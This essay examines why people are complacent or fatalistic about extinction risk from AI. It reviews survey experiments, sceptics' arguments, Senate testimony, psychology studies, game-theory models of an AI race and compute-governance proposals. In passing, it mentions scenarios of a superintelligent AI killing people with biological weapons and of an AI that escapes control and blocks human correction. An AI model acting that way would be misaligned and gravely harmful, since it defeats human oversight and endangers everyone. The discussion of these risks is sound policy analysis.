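If people are calm because the danger seems far off, telling them it is near should worry them. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarises an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a version of this idea for jobs. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group received no date. All participants then estimated when automation would take over their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were, and said whether they supported measures such as limits on automation.

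The forecasts barely changed people's expectations about when jobs would be lost, or their support for retraining and a universal basic income. Reading a forecast raised worry modestly when the researchers analysed the three forecast groups together. When they analysed each group separately, only the 2060 forecast, the most distant, raised worry significantly. They suggested that it may have seemed more credible than a claim that disruption was imminent.

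People who don't believe a forecast have no reason to be alarmed by it. The experiment therefore shows that announcing a near date has little effect, but not that people would stay calm if they were convinced the date was right. The forecast gave the year, so nobody had to extrapolate, and most people still didn't revise their expectations much. Misjudging exponential growth could at most explain why they found the early dates hard to believe.

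All this concerns work, and people might react quite differently to the danger of extinction. Many people have lost a job and found another, and governments know how to pay unemployment benefits, but nobody has experienced extinction and no benefit could make up for it.

### Sceptics who have weighed the danger

In the autumn of 2026 several writers examined the warnings and rejected them, most persistently the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", including one in which an AI that makes paperclips uses our bodies as raw material. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports that Alexander has put the chance of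 extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising until it becomes omniscience, because every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of AI has been clearly more intelligent than the last, and that skills as different as translation and forecasting have improved together. He adds that in 2022, when language models failed at problems as simple as adding one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but they soon did.

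That record is a good reason to discount Pinker's doubts about how capable AI will become, but it is a weaker answer to the point about experiments. A system far cleverer than any biologist might still have to wait weeks for cells to grow, which would give people time to notice what it was doing. So the disagreement is partly about how quickly intelligence turns into power over the physical world, and test scores cannot settle that.

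According to Robbins's (2026) satirical account of the exchange, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker also objects to the estimated odds of an AI catastrophe, calling them "moods with decimal points". The objection has some merit, since there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate. But if we don't know whether the chance is 1% or 30%, we don't know that it is negligible either.

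In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on the public, drawing on a long history of tales about intelligent machines and on the image of geniuses whose work nobody else understands. Journalists then assumed that the people who build AI must know best. Ball thinks people should dispute this framing rather than the probabilities.

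Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the suspicion that companies invented the danger for profit. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Several company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence that the fear is more than marketing, but it doesn't fully answer Ball, because academics grew up with the same stories about machines as everyone else. Still, a belief that comes from a story can be true, so Ball would need a separate argument to show that the danger is small.

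Natasha Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Lennard calls such talk "highly convenient" for executives, coming just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) had similarly objected to the original statement, arguing that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. Lennard's argument applies whatever the executives believe, so Alexander's evidence that the warnings are sincere does not rebut it. A better reply is that a warning can be both convenient and correct, and that governments can regulate data centres and test dangerous systems at the same time. Lennard's point about timing does not show that attention to one danger reduces action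 on the other, which is an empirical question.

None of these three writers is complacent about AI as a whole. Pinker proposes safeguards, by Robbins's account, and Lennard wants action on present harms. Similarly, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) tells readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* not to worry about extinction by 2030, but also that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks.

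Williams sympathises with what he calls "responsible AI scepticism", which accepts that AI is improving fast but doubts that it will soon transform the world. He thinks even the best sceptical arguments are not decisive, and show at most that the change will be slower and smaller than pessimists expect. If he is right, a careful sceptic still has a reason to support precautions, because the pessimists might be correct.

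Some people who see little danger from AI have weighed the risk and others have never considered it, but both can make the same argument. In 2023 a dissenter who admitted to not fully understanding AI asked why someone couldn't just shut off the computer. Pinker, as Robbins tells it, develops the same point further, arguing that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply. Alexander replies that people will hand over that control themselves. Pinker has heard this reply and is not persuaded, but the dissenter may never have come across it. Rethink Priorities suggested testing whether dissenters change their minds when they hear such replies. Those who had not considered the danger would be the most likely to change theirs.

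## Why do others think nothing can be done?

People may come to think that nobody can avert an AI catastrophe because of what companies and politicians say about AI, their own experience of technology, or distrust of the people in charge. Some may be trying to accept an outcome they already expect. Much of the evidence comes from research on other subjects, such as speed limits and teenagers' phone use, so it is better evidence of how fatalism about an AI catastrophe could arise than of how it usually does.

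### Talk of inevitability

In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses and grouped short passages by theme. One recurring theme was the claim that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since the algorithms are public and anyone can easily send software across the world. Sam Altman of OpenAI was less direct, describing a choice between giving people time to adjust to AI and building a very powerful system in secret, then releasing it all at once. Leach calls this a false dichotomy because both options assume that the technology will exist and differ only in how it is released.

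Some senators talked the same way. Cory Booker also said that nobody could put the genie back. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Two of the experts who testified had signed an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Yet Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers around.

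Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to think that legislation to slow or meaningfully shape AI would not happen. Blumenthal's words support only part of this. He predicted that there would be no pause, but his comparison to a gold rush without law enforcers is also an argument for enforcement, and he was chairing hearings on what the rules should be. The Live Science commenter similarly saw no good way to stop AI but still wanted safeguards.

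Leach also points out that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by presenting AI as unstoppable while warning that anything more than light regulation would hold it back. Christina Montgomery of IBM, for example, asked Congress for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, so as not to hinder innovation. The two claims are consistent only if American rules would slow American companies while other countries carried on, in which case AI would be unstoppable because of foreign rivals rather than the technology itself.

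An analysis like this can show which ideas influential people expressed publicly, but not how many members of the public adopted them. Leach gives representative quotations but did not count how often each idea came up or survey anyone who heard the hearings. The Live Science reader who wrote about the genie used the same metaphor as Dally and Booker, but it is so common that the reader could have picked it up elsewhere. To find out whether such talk makes people fatalistic, researchers could show Dally's remarks to a random half of a sample and then ask everyone in the sample whether a treaty limiting AI could work.

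Such talk also comes from outside the industry. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts: one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction; one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance faster; and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on AI's present harms. The paper argues that all three present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy each text proposes. It calls MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic", although MIRI thinks its proposed international "off switch" for AI development could help. Still, a reader who remembers the near-certain doom and forgets the "unless" could easily become a fatalist. The paper also cites an earlier study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which described AI as inevitable.

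The industry's public message has changed since September 2026, with Altman and other company heads endorsing a slower pace of AI development. If what leaders say is a major cause of fatalism, these appeals should have weakened it, at least among people who believed them.

### Feeling powerless in daily life

People might also become fatalistic because they can't control the technology in their own lives. In *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026) use the term "AI resignation" for the sense that AI is overpowering and inevitable, and that one has little power to shape the future. The idea came from workshops on subjects such as social media, data protection and the stories people tell about AI, held in 2024 and 2025 with German high-school students aged 15 to 18. The students repeatedly expressed hopelessness about the future and doubts about their own influence.

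Many of the students' remarks were about everyday frustrations. Students set screen-time limits, then turned them off and spent even longer on their phones. One, who opened TikTok whenever they started to get bored, asked, "Like, what else am I supposed to do?" Another said of schoolwork with ChatGPT, "I think we're all just getting dumber." A third had always wanted to be an architect but was no longer sure, because AI would probably be able to do the job soon. Giving up the apps was unappealing because students who did so risked losing touch with their friends.

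Siebold and colleagues developed their concept from "digital resignation". *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) defines this as the condition of people who want to control the information that companies hold about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow consider it a rational response to surveillance, and argue that routine company practices encourage it. For example, someone who has to accept a privacy policy to use a service gains little from reading it. Resigned people may therefore be judging their own situation correctly.

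Siebold and colleagues argue that resignation also makes talk of inevitability more convincing, because AI's spread looks unstoppable when people keep using systems they distrust. The companies' claims then become easier to believe, and people feel even more resigned. This is plausible, but the argument is theoretical and they did not measure whether it happens.

The workshops are weak evidence about how common resignation is. The article quotes a handful of students and does not report how many took part or how many felt resigned. Students who came to discuss data protection and predictive algorithms with researchers critical of the AI industry may also have been more likely to voice complaints. They were also talking about phones, school and careers, so applying their remarks to human extinction requires a further assumption.

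People can also feel powerless themselves without thinking that everybody is. A student who can't keep to a time limit has reason to doubt her own willpower, but she could still believe that a law against addictive design would work, and her failure might be a good reason to want one. Siebold and colleagues report that students usually blamed themselves and rarely blamed the design of the apps, which may be why they did not see their problem as one for governments. The workshops are therefore better evidence of low self-efficacy than of low collective efficacy. American polls don't suggest a uniformly resigned generation either, since under-30s in the CBS News poll were the age group most often certain that government policy would succeed.

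### Distrust and the belief that rivals won't stop

Most Americans distrust AI companies, but that alone is not enough to make someone a fatalist, since it can also be a reason to want rules. But a person who also distrusts the officials who would write and enforce those rules has nobody left to rely on.

The belief that rivals such as China will keep developing AI can make someone a fatalist even if she thinks her own government is honest and competent. The same reasoning applies to companies. Siebold and colleagues cite the journalist Karen Hao's account of OpenAI executives who answered calls for regulation by claiming that competitors would overtake OpenAI if it slowed down.

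Americans who followed the Senate hearings would have heard a lot about rivalry with other countries. Leach uses the term "AI nationalism" for the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Dally urged the senators to balance concerns about security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that China wanted its AI to reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthens democracy.

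None of this is fatalism in itself. People who want America to win the race think it matters who wins, so they believe there is something to do, which is to hurry. A fatalist may agree that China won't stop, but expects a catastrophe whoever wins. A survey question about whether China would stop could not, on its own, distinguish the two views.

Official documents give people in each country some reason to think that other countries will keep developing AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote a 2025 American order stating that the country must "act decisively to retain global leadership" in AI, and describe Russian policy as treating AI as a strategic asset in international competition. A Russian who reads the American order and an American who reads about Russian policy could both conclude that it would achieve nothing for their own country to hold back. Whether they would be right depends on whether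 countries could make and enforce an agreement, which these documents do not show.

### Fatalism as a general outlook

Some people may be fatalistic about AI because they are fatalistic about most things. This idea comes from the cultural theory of risk, which grew out of the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. The theory classifies ways of life by two features. "Group" is how closely people's lives are bound up with a group they belong to, and "grid" is how far rules and ranks restrict what they may do. The two features combine to give four outlooks:

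| | Few restrictions (low grid) | Many restrictions (high grid) |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong ties to a group** | Egalitarianism | Hierarchy |
| **Weak ties to a group** | Individualism | Fatalism |

Fatalists in this sense live by rules that other people make, and don't belong to any group through which they could change those rules. An example might be a warehouse worker on strictly supervised shifts who has no union and hardly knows her colleagues. She has learned that people above her make the decisions and that her opinion makes no difference, so she has little reason to expect decisions about AI to be different.

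If this explanation is right, people who despair of AI should despair of other dangers too. As *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes the theory, people's perceptions of different hazards vary together because they reflect the same worldview. Someone who trusts governments to deal with epidemics and nuclear weapons but thinks AI is hopeless must have some other reason for thinking so, perhaps to do with the technology itself.

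For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They measured two of the theory's outlooks, individualism and egalitarianism, along with aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. A statistical model based on age, income, politics and similar characteristics explained about 8% of the variation in support for government regulation of AI. Adding these values raised that to about 20%. Whether people expected to benefit from AI had a large effect on their support for using it, but a much smaller effect on their support for regulating it.

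Studies of other technologies have found that egalitarians tend to be wary of them, but in this survey egalitarians were more favourable to AI, perhaps because they hoped that automated decisions would be fairer. People were also keener on "careful management" of AI than on government regulation, so some of them presumably wanted AI to be controlled but doubted that the government should do it.

However, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not measure fatalism. They adapted a widely used set of questions that leaves it out, an omission other researchers have criticised. The closest statement in their survey was "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", one of four measuring scepticism about technology. A fatalist would probably agree with it, but so would many people who want the government to step in. The survey therefore supports the idea that general values shape opinions about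 AI, but it does not show whether Douglas and Wildavsky's fatalists are the people who think an AI catastrophe is unavoidable.

### Making peace with what seems settled

People sometimes change what they want to fit what they expect to get. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) tested whether people also persuade themselves that an unwelcome outcome is not so bad (a "sweet lemon") when it looks likely.

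In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, researchers gave 288 people a questionnaire with an invented expert forecast. Depending on the version, the experts predicted a clear win for Al Gore, a narrow one, a tie, or a narrow or clear win for George W. Bush. Everyone then rated how desirable a win for each candidate would be. Republicans rated a Bush presidency as less desirable when he seemed likely to lose, and a Gore presidency as more desirable when Gore seemed likely to win. Democrats showed a similar pattern, although the rise in their ratings of Bush was small and just short of statistical significance. The ratings of people who supported neither party hardly varied with the forecast, perhaps because they cared less who won.

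In a second experiment, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in their tuition fees. Students rated a very large change as more desirable when it was more likely, even if it was an increase. The likelihood of a small change made no difference to their ratings. Students still much preferred a decrease to an increase, so expecting a large increase made them dislike it less but did not make them want it.

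Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, compared how people respond to an unwelcome rule when it is certain and when it is only likely. They told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group also read that the new limits would definitely come into force, and another that they would do so if a majority of officials voted for them, which was likely. A third group read nothing about a new law. Compared with that group, students who thought the limits were certain viewed them more favourably, while those who thought the limits could still fail viewed them less favourably. Both effects came from students who drove frequently.

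A follow-up study asked 258 Americans how much using a phone while driving mattered to them. Those who read that a ban was certain said phone use mattered less to them than those who read nothing about a ban. Those who read that officials might still reject the ban said phone use mattered more, even if the chance of rejection was quite small. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India. Kristin Laurin told the Association for Psychological Science that there is no point in "hitting my head against the wall" over a restriction one can do nothing about, but that wanting the forbidden thing more is worthwhile if there is a chance of beating the restriction.

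The two sets of experiments give conflicting results for outcomes that are likely but not certain. Kay and colleagues found that students became less opposed to a large fee increase as it became more likely, whereas Laurin and colleagues found that people resisted a rule until it was certain. Perhaps people react differently to losing a freedom than to losing money or an election. If they see AI as something others are imposing on them, Laurin's results suggest that even a slim chance of stopping it would make them oppose it more strongly.

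### From fatalism to acceptance

These experiments suggest how a fatalist could stop worrying. Suppose a man fears AI but is sure that companies will keep building it. He can't make AI safer, but he can make himself feel better by thinking about the diseases it might cure and telling himself that the warnings are exaggerated. If he succeeds, he will have become complacent without hearing any new evidence that AI is safe. The respondent who told Rethink Priorities that AI was inevitable, and complained that people forget its advantages, may have reached that view this way, or may never have been worried.

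There are probably limits to what people will accept because it is certain. Laurin and colleagues suspect that some restrictions are too abhorrent to accept even when they are certain to take effect, such as a law requiring the state to arrange all marriages. Extinction is more abhorrent than that, so people may accept the development of AI much more easily than the prospect of dying from it. The Live Science reader who was thankful to be old had found a consolation, but didn't seem to welcome what they expected to happen.

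Americans have not become more accepting of AI so far. In 2025, most already expected superhuman AI, yet the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives has grown since April of that year. Some people may have come to accept AI, but if so, more people became worried about it.

More people might accept AI once it has changed their lives. The three field studies in *Inaugurating Rationalization* found that people justified a change more in the days after it took effect than in the days before. The changes included San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles and Donald Trump's presidency. If AI follows the same pattern, people could object to a powerful system while it is only a forecast, then come to terms with it soon after its release.

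The evidence for this kind of adjustment is not strong enough to rely on heavily. The speed-limit experiment had only 76 participants, and some effects in both sets of experiments were of borderline significance. Kay and colleagues also drew partly on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds among other things that people change their attitudes to fit what they have done. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) repeated a classic test of that theory in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, some of whom wrote essays against their own opinions. The results did not support the prediction that people who felt free to refuse would change their minds more. That experiment was about people's own actions rather than events they expect, so it doesn't refute Kay's or Laurin's findings, but it is a reason to want larger tests of them.

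### Is fatalism a cause of inaction or an excuse?

Fatalism may stop people from acting, but some people may also have become fatalists because they didn't want to act. Believing that nothing would help relieves them of any duty to write letters or go to meetings, and of guilt for staying at home. *Overly convenient clusters*, an essay posted on an online forum, illustrates this with Aesop's fox. The fox is tempted to conclude that he could never have reached the grapes, even though a ladder might have helped, because giving up on them spares him the pain of feeling impotent.

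Politicians can find fatalism convenient too. Leach argues that a belief in inevitability makes legislators' work easier because they can ignore difficult problems. Companies that want to avoid regulation have an obvious interest in the same belief.

Some of the evidence suggests that the belief can come first. Laurin and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to read that a rule was certain, so existing wishes could not have produced the difference between the groups. The experiment shows that believing something is settled can weaken opposition to it, although it measured attitudes rather than protest. The German students also seem to have tried to limit their screen time before they decided it was futile. But few people have tried to change AI policy, so most of those who call it hopeless can't have learned this from their own failures.

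Both explanations predict that fatalists will be less politically active than other people, so a survey that found this would not settle which is right. A third explanation could also account for the result: exhaustion or low spirits may make people both gloomy and inactive.

An experiment could help show whether pessimism keeps people from acting. Researchers would give a random half of the participants good evidence that a measure could work, such as a credible way to verify a treaty, and later count how many people in each half contacted a legislator. If the evidence made people more likely to do so, their earlier pessimism was at least part of what had held them back. If it persuaded them but they still did nothing, the pessimism was probably not the main obstacle. If they kept finding new reasons why the measure would fail, their pessimism would start to look like an excuse.

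The other experiment would change how much people expect to be asked to do, while keeping the evidence the same. Everyone would read the same description of a treaty and estimate its chance of success, but the researchers would tell half of them beforehand that they were about to be asked to spend a Saturday campaigning for it. The request doesn't make the treaty less likely to work, so if the people who expected it gave lower estimates, they would be adjusting their beliefs to justify saying no.

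Both explanations could be true of the same person. Someone might give up on AI policy for good reasons, then grow used to not having to act and stop paying attention to news that ought to change her mind. And even if it is convenient to believe that nothing can be done, the belief may still be true.

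## Does it follow from "it is too hard" that nothing can be done?

Whatever leads people to fatalism, they may still be right. Written out in full, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can make advanced AI safe in the time available.
2. Nobody can slow its development.
3. One person's support for a measure changes nothing.
4. So there is no reason to support any measure.

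If the premises were literally true, the conclusion would follow, at least for anyone who supports measures only for their results. But people who call something "too hard" usually mean that it will very probably fail, and the conclusion does not follow from that. Suppose a woman is 90% sure nobody can make AI safe in time and 90% sure nobody can slow it down. By her own estimates, there is at least a 10% chance that she is wrong about one or both. If the two questions are independent, the chance is 19%, but they are probably connected, since slower development would give safety researchers more time. If she is wrong, people might still try and fail to prevent a catastrophe, but there would be something worth trying.

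### If it is fated, why call a doctor?

Some fatalists give no premises and simply say that whatever is going to happen will happen. Ancient philosophers called this the idle argument, or lazy argument. Cicero's *de Fato*, written in 44 BC, applies it to illness. According to the argument, you are fated either to recover or not to recover, and your fate will be the same whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

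The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that fate governs every event, but he rejected this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, he distinguished simple outcomes from conjoined ones, which are fated together with the actions that bring them about. If a patient is fated to recover because a doctor treats her, it is false that she would have recovered without one. In another of his examples, a coat is fated to last, but only because its owner is also fated to take care of it.

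Cicero's example of a simple outcome, one that would happen whatever anyone did, is Socrates' death on a certain day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this "quite inapt", because the day of Socrates' death depends partly on what Socrates does. People who say that an AI catastrophe will happen whatever anyone does may be making the same mistake. Even if the future is already settled, whether a catastrophe happens may depend partly on whether governments sign a treaty.

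Scholars still argue about how well the Stoics' reply works. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one later version of the idle argument against them. But that dispute is about whether people can deliberate effectively if everything is determined, and few people who despair about AI do so because they are determinists. Chrysippus's reply shows that fate alone is no reason to skip the doctor, but it leaves open whether the doctor can help, since some patients die despite the best treatment.

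### Can anybody make advanced AI safe in time?

The best case for the first premise is that researchers have not solved alignment and may not have long to do it. According to Hubinger, even Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Researchers may also get only one attempt, because a system that escapes control could prevent people from correcting it.

Some researchers have nevertheless become much more hopeful. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Transformer,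 however, reports that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

When specialists disagree this much, nobody can justifiably be certain that the problem can't be solved. But two people changing their minds doesn't show that AI is safe, and the optimists' views don't justify relaxing, since even a 5% chance of extinction would be among the worst dangers people have ever faced.

### Has anybody held back a valuable technology?

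In 2022, many people who feared AI assumed that nobody could slow it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2022) pointed out a double standard. People in AI safety had spent about 15 years on the extremely ambitious project of designing a godlike, perfectly good AI. When that proved too hard, they dismissed the idea of stopping dangerous AI because it would require coordinating too many people. Grace thought that slowing AI deserved as much ambition as making it safe.

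Grace gave examples of societies holding back valuable technologies out of caution or on ethical grounds. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, mostly without an explicit agreement. Valuable technologies can also be slow to arrive when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

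None of these cases closely resembles AI. Human cloning offers no quick fortune and little military power, while AI may offer both. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons only after several of them had built the bomb, which would be too late for a technology whose first serious accident could kill everyone. Grace's examples therefore refute the idea that people always build whatever is profitable, but they don't show that people could stop AI.

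Grace also criticised a habit of treating any delay that cannot last forever as worthless. A one-year delay gives some of the world's eight billion people another year to work on the problem. It also gives politics time to change, and public opinion can change fast, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus was spreading. Grace was only tentatively in favour of slowing AI, and acknowledged that with a delay, people alive today might die before AI produces the medicine that would have saved them.

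### When would rival states choose to pause?

The strongest argument that nobody can slow AI is that rival states won't stop. On this view, each country does better by continuing whether or not the other stops, so both continue even if both would prefer that everyone stopped. After a public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan to build it, with investments of over $53 billion.

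Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their model, two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing improves a country's chance of getting there first, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both.

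A state receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs both states *C*, so if *C* is 5, the catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe victory is good. A state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

Here *s* is the chance that the state's own AI would be safe if it won, and *r* is the same chance for its rival. Each is 1 if that state pauses and 0.85 if it races. The probabilities of winning depend on how far ahead one state is and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

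Suppose that the rivals are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale). Each would win half the time if both made the same choice, but a state that raced while its rival paused would win 82% of the time. The equations then give these payoffs:

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
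|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, as the critics of a pause say. When *C* is 10, it does better by pausing whatever its rival does. When *C* is 5, it does best by matching its rival. A mutual pause and a mutual race are then both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone, but both states would prefer the pause. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust", and with these assumptions it holds for *C* from about 1.6 to about 8.9.

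Greater uncertainty makes pausing more attractive, because a state that races is less sure of winning. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize for the winner also lowers them. If one state has a lead, it may pause while the other races for a small chance of overtaking it.

Grace had reached a similar result with simpler numbers. In one game, a side that builds AI gives up one unit and creates a 50% chance that everybody loses ten, but if it builds alone and survives, it takes ten units from the other side. There, too, each side should build if the other will and otherwise hold back.

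The model has important limits. It has only two states, each of which chooses once and acts as a single decision-maker, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. It also leaves out the problem of checking whether a rival has paused. It assumes that a state which pauses and later wins will always have safe AI, which a fatalist denies. If nobody could ever make superintelligence safe, a pause would have to last indefinitely and the payoffs would be different.

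Another difficulty is that leaders act on the cost they perceive. President Trump, who said in September that he had no concerns about extinction, would presumably choose as if *C* were low. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But a president may not share voters' worries. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, though anyone can check the equations. The model disproves the claim that self-interest must always drive states to race, but it doesn't establish whether pausing is in America's and China's interest.

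### How long will governments be able to stop AI?

Even if governments agreed to a pause, they would need a way to enforce it. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI examines how they could lose that ability. He starts from a plan in which states ban training AI systems using more than a certain amount of computing power. They would gather large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would get around the limit, and inspect one another.

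Such a plan may be workable now because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, and most of the computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Training a leading model can take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but anyone with a copy of the finished model can run it on a few. Once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to watch much smaller groups of chips. Deleting the model would not reassure other countries, because nobody knows how to prove that no copy survives.

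Training is also becoming more efficient. Estimates suggest that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. At the higher rate, it would take about 28 in two years. If progress continued until a single consumer chip was enough, Barnett thinks governments could probably no longer control AI by controlling chips.

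Barnett also rates how easily people could reverse each development. More efficient methods and the creation or release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse, since people can't unlearn a discovery. But several of the political obstacles that fatalists often give as reasons why nothing can be done are reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspections and the influence of AI companies. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, even though they deeply distrusted each other.

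For now, Barnett's analysis supports acting urgently, because governments that wait could lose options that no later agreement would restore. If they waited too long, the same analysis would support fatalism. Nobody knows where the point of no return is, and governments might recognise it only after passing it. Barnett therefore recommends relatively cheap steps that keep a halt possible without yet halting anything, such as keeping track of chips and building devices into them that report their location.

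People who doubt the danger could object that tracking so much hardware would give governments too much power. A fatalist could object that governments won't do even this. The fatalist may be right, but is predicting choices that governments have not yet made.

### What is one person's support worth?

Many people accept that governments could act but think that their own support would make no difference. An invented example shows how much a small difference can matter. Suppose that a campaign raises a law's chance of passing from 10% to 12%, and that the law, if passed, would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The campaign then cuts the risk by 2% of one percentage point, or 0.02 of a point. That is one chance in 5,000 of preventing extinction. With eight billion people alive, it saves 1.6 million lives on average:

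0.02 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 1,600,000

The campaign will still probably fail, because the law has an 88% chance of not passing. Even if it passes, it will probably make no difference to whether humanity survives. The 1.6 million is an average over all possible outcomes, most of which are the same as they would have been without the campaign.

If 100,000 people campaigned, the average would be 16 lives each. Most of their letters might change nothing, for instance if legislators responded only once the number of letters passed some threshold. But nobody would know in advance which letter would change the outcome, so each would have a small chance of doing so.

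The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that ignoring small chances is a mistake when the stakes are high. It may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million. Small chances also add up. If every component of every reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a disaster, and engineers ignored each of these chances, a disaster would soon happen.

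If we applied Parfit's principle without limit, anybody could demand our help by describing a large enough disaster, however far-fetched. Philosophers disagree about how to avoid this. But a chance of one in 5,000 is far larger than the chances that raise this problem. People install smoke alarms to guard against a much smaller yearly chance of dying in a fire.

A stronger objection is that the probabilities are made up. If the law would cut the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the campaign still saves 16,000 lives on average. But the law might also raise the risk, for example by driving research into secret military programmes. If there is a 60% chance that it would lower the risk by one point and a 40% chance that it would raise it by one point, the expected benefit falls to 320,000 lives. If the chances are even, it falls to zero. People therefore need good reason to think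 that the law would do more good than harm before they join the campaign, and the huge number of lives at stake is not such a reason.

Suppose the law would also delay medical advances, and two million people would die as a result. The campaign makes the law only two percentage points more likely, so it would cause 40,000 expected deaths, far fewer than 1.6 million. But the campaigners also spend time and money, and they might have saved more lives by working on something else. A person who campaigns against malaria instead may be making a sensible choice, and doesn't have to believe that nothing can be done about AI.

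### How fatalism can make itself true

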